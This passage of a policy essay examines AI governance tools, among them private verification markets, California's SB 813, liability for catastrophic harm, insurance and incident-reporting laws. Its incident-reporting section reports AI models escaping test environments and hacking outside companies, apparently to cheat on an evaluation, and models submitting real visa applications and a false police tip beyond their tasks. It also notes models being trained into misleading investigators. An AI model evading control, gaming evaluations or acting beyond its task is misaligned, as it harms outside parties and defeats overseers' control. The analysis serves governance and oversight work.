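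Developers may choose the laxest regulator. Suppose two regulators each charge $10 million a year, but meeting the strict one's demands costs a developer another $40 million and meeting the lax one's costs $5 million. Every developer saves $35 million by choosing the lax regulator, so the strict one has to relax its demands or lose its clients.

The threat of losing its license is meant to keep a regulator from doing this. If being lax brings in an extra $20 million of business a year, and losing the license would cost $100 million, being lax is profitable only if the government's chance of catching the regulator is below 20 percent a year.

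*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theoretic model to study how the government should reward private regulators. In the model, paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly because companies adjust their behavior to how closely regulators check them, and a regulator whose clients all behave well earns nothing for its effort. It works better to reward regulators by default and withhold the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

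Both remedies require the government to notice failures. It can do this for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but not for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government tolerates a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, and a lax regulator's clients run a 1 percent chance. The lax regulator still has a 95 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.5 percent for a regulator that meets the target. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, as in the example about toxins, which would require the technical experts it has trouble hiring. Hadfield and Clark concede that their scheme reduces this need but doesn't remove it.

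### SB 813 in California

The policy writer Dean Ball adapted the idea to frontier developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom also sponsored California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced.

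Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy oversight, while SB 813 offered a reward to those who volunteered for it. Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI systems, and certification would protect against lawsuits for injury or property damage unless the harm was intentional. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this near-total immunity. It warned that certifiers competing for clients would have reason to lower their standards, and noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

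TechNet, a trade association, opposed the bill and wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies instead. Consumer lawyers and children's groups objected to the immunity. One coalition said that if an armed drone run by an AI system that a private body had certified accidentally brought down an airliner, the victims' families could not sue the system's developer. The immunity would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but it would also have removed the fear of being sued, which is an existing incentive to be careful.

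Legislators weakened the bill in stages:

| Version | Who sets the rules | What a developer gains from certification or an audit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers, chosen by the attorney general | Near-total immunity from lawsuits over accidents |
| After amendments in April 2025 | The same, under state regulations | A presumption of due care, which victims can rebut |
| June 2026 | A new seven-member state commission | Recognition for exceeding minimum standards |
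| Signed in September 2026 | An existing state agency | Evidence that a court may consider |

The Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill 10 to 0 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026), and the full Senate later passed it 31 to 7. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on August 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). The Senate accepted the final version 37 to 0 the same day, and the governor signed it on September 9.

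Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire a verifier. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish the criteria for becoming an "independent verification organization". Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The adopted law will give the state a list of approved verifiers, but it gives developers little reason to hire one.

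### Verification bills elsewhere

Other legislatures have gone further, at least on paper. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. According to AI Frontiers, certification by one of these verifiers would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study of this approach, and Ohio has a bill.

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Earlier versions of two 2025 California laws, SB 53 on frontier models and SB 243 on companion chatbots, also required audits, but the versions that passed did not.

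The closest thing to a full regulatory market is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Its strictest requirements would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each would have to retain a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Violations could cost a developer $1 million a day.

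The act would also bar states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and the summary lists SB 315 as a law this clause targets. If the act passed, a national market could replace the only compulsory state audits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still in a House committee in September.

### Liability for more than a company can pay

A company that can pay at most $10 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $10 billion of harm or $1 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" to the extent that it can't pay what a court might order.

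Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $10 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $5 million to the developer. If it cost $100 million, a developer that considered only its legal liability would not buy it.

Under ordinary negligence law, the developer might not pay even the $10 billion, because victims have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement, but a company still can't pay more than it has.

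In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability. When a smaller accident revealed a risk of a much larger one, they would add punitive damages for the larger accident's potential harm, because nobody could compensate for it afterwards.

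In the example, the developer could never pay $990 billion of the harm. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected uncompensated harm is $990 million a year. If the same fault causes a smaller accident every two years on average, each accident should bring punitive damages of $1.98 billion. With these damages in place, a safeguard that halved both risks would save the developer about $500 million a year, so paying $100 million for it would make sense.

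The scheme depends on the smaller accidents happening often. If one happened only once in 20 years, the award would have to be $19.8 billion, again more than the developer can pay. Courts would also need to estimate the chance of the large accident, which has never happened. If they put it at 1 in 10,000, the award would fall to a tenth of its size. A developer might also find it cheaper to prevent the small accidents than the large one.

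Another obstacle is that American constitutional law limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages for an accident that did $50 million of damage would therefore usually have to stay below $500 million, about a quarter of what the example requires.

Legislators have mostly taken up the strict liability part. A 2025 Rhode Island senate bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries their models cause to non-users, but the legislature did not pass it that year. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue over defective AI systems as they can over other defective products.

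The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, and member states must apply them from December 9, 2026. But these rules are meant to compensate victims of defective products, and they do not charge developers for catastrophes that have not yet happened.

A liability law applies to every developer that does business in the state or country, so it partly solves the coordination problem too. But the law's effect on a cautious company's rivals depends on how much those rivals can pay. This is one reason to require insurance, which would add to what a developer can pay.

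### How insurance could price risk

AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers that developers choose and pay. Its reason is that a verifier may lose business or a license for approving a dangerous system, whereas an insurer has to pay the claims from its own capital.

The basic price of a policy is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. If a company has a 2 percent chance each year of a $100 million loss, the insurer needs at least $2 million a year, plus its expenses and profit. If a content filter cuts the chance to 1 percent, the insurer can charge $1 million less, and the company gains by installing the filter if it costs less than that a year. The Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers also benefit directly from reducing risks once they have sold a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and devices that monitor driving.

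Insurance works best when losses are frequent and independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The average total loss is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed $130 million, so a premium of $13,000 per business is enough.

Now suppose all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but there is no loss in 99 years out of 100 and a $10 billion loss in the other. The insurer needs access to $10 billion at all times, and the investors who provide it will want to be paid for the risk of losing it.

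Rare losses are also hard to price. If 20 developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe, that record is statistically compatible with any annual risk from zero to about 1.5 percent per developer. The basic premium for $1 billion of cover would be $1 million at a risk of 0.1 percent and $15 million at 1.5 percent. An insurer with no better information will charge careful developers too much, charge reckless ones too little or refuse to insure either.

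CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies missing information as the main problem in insuring businesses that use AI. Insurers can't see which models their clients run, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. They therefore can't tell whether the riskiest companies are buying the most cover, or whether clients become careless once insured. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to charge for the risk but did little to reduce it, and CSIS notes that they never developed ways to verify their clients' security.

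### Exclusions, specialist cover and the nuclear precedent

Some insurers are leaving AI out of ordinary business policies. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

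Some companies have begun to sell insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, launched a liability policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. These products suit losses such as those caused by a chatbot that gives customers wrong information or an agent that damages a client's data. They are early trials of insurance as a safety mechanism, and none comes close to covering a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

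Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. American insurers together offered at most $60 million of cover per reactor, far less than a serious accident could cost, and companies were reluctant to build reactors while their liability was unlimited. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of large reactors buy the available insurance, added $500 million of government indemnity and capped total liability at the sum of the two.

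Congress later replaced the government's share with a levy on the industry. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion.

The act secured some compensation for victims and allowed the industry to grow, but it does little to tie what operators pay to the risk they create. A careful operator owes the same maximum contribution as a careless one, and no operator has to pay for harm above the cap. The United States relies on government licensing and inspection for safety. A $16 billion fund would cover 1.6 percent of the harm from a trillion-dollar AI catastrophe.

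Trout (2024) proposes an AI indemnity program that would correct the first of these weaknesses. Developers of the largest models would have to buy indemnity directly from the government at a price based on their risk, so better safeguards could lower their fees. Trout would make these developers strictly and exclusively liable because they can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. But the government, like private insurers, would have trouble estimating each developer's risk. Trout also acknowledges that governments themselves could not pay the damages from an existential catastrophe.

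### Whether law or measurement is missing

The British government has tried to build a market in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, without requiring anyone to buy it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in this market, which together contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Firms that independently check other companies' systems are a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. A government study a year earlier put its potential in 2035 at £6.53 billion, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

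The roadmap lists four obstacles to third-party checks: uncertain quality, a shortage of skilled people, poor access to information about the systems, and the difficulty of keeping up with new AI. Nobody has settled which standards a check should meet. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the national accreditation service does not accredit any existing AI assurance certificates, so buyers can't easily tell a good certificate from a worthless one.

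All of these barriers affect supply. The earlier study also found that demand was weak because potential customers did not understand the risks, the rules or what they would gain from assurance. A legal requirement would at least oblige them to buy it.

Private auditing of medical devices spread quickly. Five countries, including the United States and Japan, agreed to accept a single audit by an approved private company in place of separate national ones. Clark and Hadfield report that participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditing companies competing for the work. Canada had announced that from 2019 manufacturers would need the new audit to keep selling many of their devices there, which probably explains much of the growth. However, the auditors already had an accepted international standard to apply.

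Business groups in California, including the state Chamber of Commerce, have cited the lack of such standards as a reason not to require audits yet. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules about who may audit and how, not a lack of interest. The argument for waiting is partly circular, since few people will train as AI auditors or invest in better tests while nobody has to hire them. Hadfield and Clark expect that setting a firm date by which companies must buy private regulators' services would attract the investment.

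Whether existing audit methods are enough depends on what the auditor has to find out. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer followed the law and its own published safety framework. Existing methods are enough for this once the auditor has access to the records. Such audits lacked demand mainly because no law required them. New York's hiring law shows that a mandate also needs a clear scope and enforcement.

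Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article by Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares this verification to a crash test. Engineers can crash a car and measure the forces on a dummy, but there is no agreed test that turns a model's behavior into a probability of catastrophe. Insurers need that probability to set a premium. A law can therefore create demand for verification or insurance before anyone can supply it.

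### Capture and the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies are the best-known example of private companies taking on a regulatory role. They grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to repay, and investors originally paid for the grades. In the 1930s, governments began to use the grades in regulation, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds with low grades. In the 1970s, the agencies started charging bond issuers instead of investors. Issuers were then paying the agencies whose good grades they needed in order to sell to regulated buyers.

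Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to securities built from risky mortgages, then abruptly downgraded whole classes of them to junk. Competition did not reliably keep their ratings accurate. Clark and Hadfield cite a study of Standard & Poor's, which lost some of its reputation after errors forced it to withdraw ratings. It recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

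Clark and Hadfield attribute the failure to a lack of oversight. The US regulator had approved the agencies without supervising them and had shielded them from lawsuits, and a 2006 law prohibited it from regulating their methods. In a regulatory market, the government would supervise the private regulators. This should also be easier than supervising every company, because the government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand developers.

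This defense is only partly convincing, because oversight remained weak even after the crisis. Congress created an office to review the credit rating agencies every year, but the office could not bring enforcement actions itself, and its public reports did not name the agencies that broke the rules. The agencies were also hard to punish because so many financial regulations relied on their ratings. Governments may fail to supervise AI verifiers for the same reasons they are reluctant to regulate AI developers directly.

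Frontier AI verifiers would also have very few customers. If six developers had to hire verifiers and three verifiers shared them equally, each verifier would get half its income from each of its two clients. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support competing regulators. SB 813's ban on payments tied to the result would not remove the pressure to please clients, since a verifier paid a fixed fee could still lose next year's contract for reporting bad news.

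Changing how verifiers are paid would help more. Anthropic has suggested government funding, or a pool that developers pay into, so that no verifier depends on a particular client. The government could also assign verifiers to developers. That would stop developers from looking for the laxest verifier, but it would also remove much of the competition that was supposed to produce better methods. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose their own verifiers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers are still independent, which could reveal capture but would not stop it.

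Medical device auditing is a more encouraging example. Manufacturers there also pay their auditors, but government officials watch some of the audits, and an auditor would have to win over several governments to corrupt the system. Auditors also have thousands of potential clients, so they can risk losing one. Clark and Hadfield considered it too early to tell whether the audits made devices safer, so the program is better evidence that a mandate can create a market for audits than that such a market protects the public.

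Private verification is more likely to work for the many businesses that use AI in hiring, medicine or transport than for the few frontier developers, because those businesses could support several competing verifiers and their failures are frequent enough to measure statistically. Insurers need records of these failures as much as verifiers do, but companies have little reason to publish them voluntarily.

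## Mandatory incident reporting

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious failures to the authorities. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Incident reporting is meant for such events, but California officials said the state's law did not require a report.

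### The aviation model

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

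The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Many pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong.
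2. Analysts read it, call the reporter if anything is unclear, and then remove names and other identifying details.
3. NASA adds anonymous reports to a public database and alerts the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been accidental, and the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

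NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and has collected more than two million. Because people choose what to report, the database can't show how common a hazard is. Flying has also become safer for many other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the reports.

The system is voluntary, but accidents go through a separate channel in which airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates independently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries and used a working definition of an incident that includes harm and near misses. It noted that there was still no consensus on what an AI incident is.

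Near misses are worth reporting because they are more frequent than accidents and harm no one. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous actions by AI agents before anyone gets hurt, a rule that covers near misses as well as harm yields 100 reports instead of one. Sharing reports also helps. If a fault appears once a year at each of six developers, sharing lets each of them see six examples a year instead of one.

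### Where the comparison breaks down

Incident reporting should transfer from aviation to AI because developers train similar systems in similar ways, so one company's failure is often a warning to the rest. But aviation has several advantages that AI lacks.

Anonymity is harder to preserve in AI incident reporting than in aviation, where a pilot's report is one of thousands. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed description of an incident may identify the company even without its name. The AI laws also require the company to report, whereas NASA receives aviation reports directly from the people who were there.

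Trade secrets are also a bigger problem in AI than in aviation. A rival airline learns little of commercial value from a pilot's mistake, but a full account of how a model misbehaved in training may reveal how the developer trains its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement to share such information with one another, covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but that it was unclear how they were using it.

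The most serious difference is that a pilot who nearly hits another plane usually knows it, while a developer running huge numbers of agents learns of a near miss only if its monitoring detects it. The developer also cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of an open model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody can reliably prevent this. It also cites a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapted as it spread. A law that covers only frontier developers would miss such an attack.

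### What California cut

In March 2024, Dixon and Frase wrote in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that the United States had no coordinated policy for collecting and using reports of AI incidents. Later that year, California's legislature passed a reporting requirement as part of SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

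Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach but took no position on particular bills. The group's priorities included incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener put these into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

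The new law dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, ban on unsafe releases and compulsory audits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it also left out the earlier bill's liability for developers. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "much narrower than its predecessor". The deadline for most incident reports was extended from 72 hours to 15 days, and the maximum fine became $1 million.

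The most important change to incident reporting between SB 1047 and SB 53 was in the definition of an incident. SB 1047 covered any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of its controls. Most of SB 53's definition requires that somebody has already been hurt. One threshold became stricter on developers during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the final law starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

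New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an earlier version that covered events showing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act replaces the earlier wording with California's definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the amended act has lower fines than the original proposal and no audits, but keeps the 72-hour deadline.

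### The laws compared

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "serious incident".

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
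|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Anyone who has trained or begun training a model with over 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
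| What counts | Death or injury after tampering with model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | The same | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
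| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Are reports public? | No; anonymized summaries from 2027 | No; summaries from 2028 | No; summaries from 2029 | No |

The sponsor of the Illinois law confirmed its deadlines in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's requirements for safety frameworks and audits start in January 2028, a year after its other requirements.

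The state laws require all frontier developers to report incidents, but only those with over $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to do so. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, 300 times California's.

The similarity of the state laws makes them easier to follow, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes it to deliberate coordination among the three states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defense of letting developers write their own safety frameworks, but it is less convincing for incident reports, since a state can learn about new kinds of failure only if its definition of an incident is wide enough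 to include them. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same gaps.

### The Hugging Face breach

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the breach. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considers the event below the reporting threshold.

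SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.** There were no reports of injuries, so this clause does not apply, whatever the models reached inside Hugging Face.
2. **A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.** The models' conduct matches two of the kinds that the law lists: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But a catastrophic risk must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The known damage was nowhere near that, and the law does not count a fall in a company's share price.
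3. **A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This is the only clause that requires no harm. However, it excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

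The first three clauses clearly exclude the breach, but the fourth is arguable. The models did get around OpenAI's controls, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a breakout that had gone on for months before the hack. An attack on a real company could also be evidence of a greater risk of catastrophic cyberattacks. But breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deception, and OpenAI could argue that its security evaluation was meant to elicit hacking, although presumably not of an outside company. California's reading is defensible, but a stricter regulator might have disagreed.

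The main gap in the law is that losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone is injured. The law's whistleblower chapter sets the same condition for loss of control, even though it counts some property damage from tampering with model weights. The models' unreleased status was not in itself the obstacle, because the law covers internal use and its reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with that use.

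SB 1047 would probably have covered the breach, because the models acted in a way nobody had requested and the controls on them failed. The state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

OpenAI did notify the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank. The AI Act's definition may not have required this, since the breach caused no known deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The notification suggests that a broader list of incidents can bring in reports that a narrow one would miss. GovAI points out that the EU still doesn't require an independent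 investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

US federal law did not fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. If none of these rules applies, a company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

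### How the other incidents became known

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Matias and Zhang write that such incidents at other firms had gone undiscovered or undisclosed until then. One company's report apparently led others to search their own records, as incident reporting is supposed to do. But OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary and public, and a confidential report to a state agency might not have had the same effect.

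In October, Anthropic disclosed several more episodes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model went to the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

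Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic discovered the tip.

A reporting deadline cannot shorten the time before a developer discovers an incident. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers it, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Even if the false tip had counted as a critical safety incident, Anthropic could have missed it for two months and still met the deadline. A law that penalizes late reports but not weak monitoring may even reward a company for not looking for incidents. Anthropic did look for them, and much of the public evidence about such incidents comes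 from companies that investigated themselves.

Other cases came from outside the companies. GovAI lists independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators among the sources, but no state's reporting system.

### Proposals after the breach

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. Constantin notes that OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

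Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and reports that the company had paused some internal work until its controls were stronger. An outside expert told the reporter that OpenAI could absorb such costs more easily than its competitors, so a stricter law might protect its lead, which may be part of the motive for the request. The request also fits the coordination explanation, because a company already paying for a safeguard loses less business to rivals if the law makes them pay too.

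In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for this. The day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation.

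The guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Events caused mainly by an attacker manipulating the agent do not count. The guidance has a separate category for control near misses, and recommends tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes work.

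The choice of definition makes a large difference. Except for the state's decision on Hugging Face, the answers below are interpretations of the wording.

| Event | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | OpenAI's proposal | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Visa applications | Not covered | Doubtful | Not covered | Covered |
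| False police tip | Not covered | Doubtful | Not covered | Probably covered |

OpenAI's proposal would fix the law for the kind of incident that had just embarrassed the company, but not for the two Anthropic cases. The federal definition is closest to aviation's idea of a near miss, but following it is optional.

GovAI made seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
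3. Have independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

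Together these would bring AI incident reporting much closer to aviation's. The third resembles the work of the National Transportation Safety Board, and the sixth resembles the FAA's waiver of penalties. Better attribution and records would help with incidents that developers don't notice at first. In Britain, Shaffer Shane had earlier proposed that the government build its own capacity to monitor and investigate AI incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

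### Over-reporting, lawsuits and leaks

A wider duty could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. If agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and exceeded their instructions in one out of 100,000, regulators would receive 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. NASA handles more than that, but it has trained analysts and 50 years of practice. California assigned the work to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to fires and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, identifies sorting incoming reports as one of the state's early design choices. One solution is to require immediate reports only for serious events and periodic summaries for the rest, so the risk of over-reporting is a weak argument for excluding the Hugging Face breach.

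Liability is harder to deal with. Hoefer notes that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. A maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report is a poor deterrent to a company that fears a $50 million lawsuit. Matias and Zhang also argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file.

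IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbor from liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually for participating in good faith. Like the immunity in early versions of SB 813, a broad safe harbor could leave victims without compensation. A narrower one could bar courts from using the report itself as evidence but let victims prove the same facts in other ways. Similarly, the FAA's waiver protects pilots from certain penalties but not from the consequences of an accident.

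Reports could also leak. A government file on unfixed weaknesses in frontier models would attract hackers, and a developer that had to report to three states, the EU and a federal agency would create five such files. All three state laws allow an equivalent federal system to satisfy their reporting requirements, although New York would still want copies. The three laws also exempt reports from public-records requests.

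However, secrecy prevents other developers from learning from the reports. NASA removes the names and then publishes detailed accounts, but the states will publish only anonymized, combined figures. With so few developers, it would be difficult to add much detail without revealing who was involved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry's own safety body, stresses getting timely warnings to those who can act on them. State agencies could do this by sending confidential technical warnings to every frontier developer, but the laws don't require it.

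### Adopted in form

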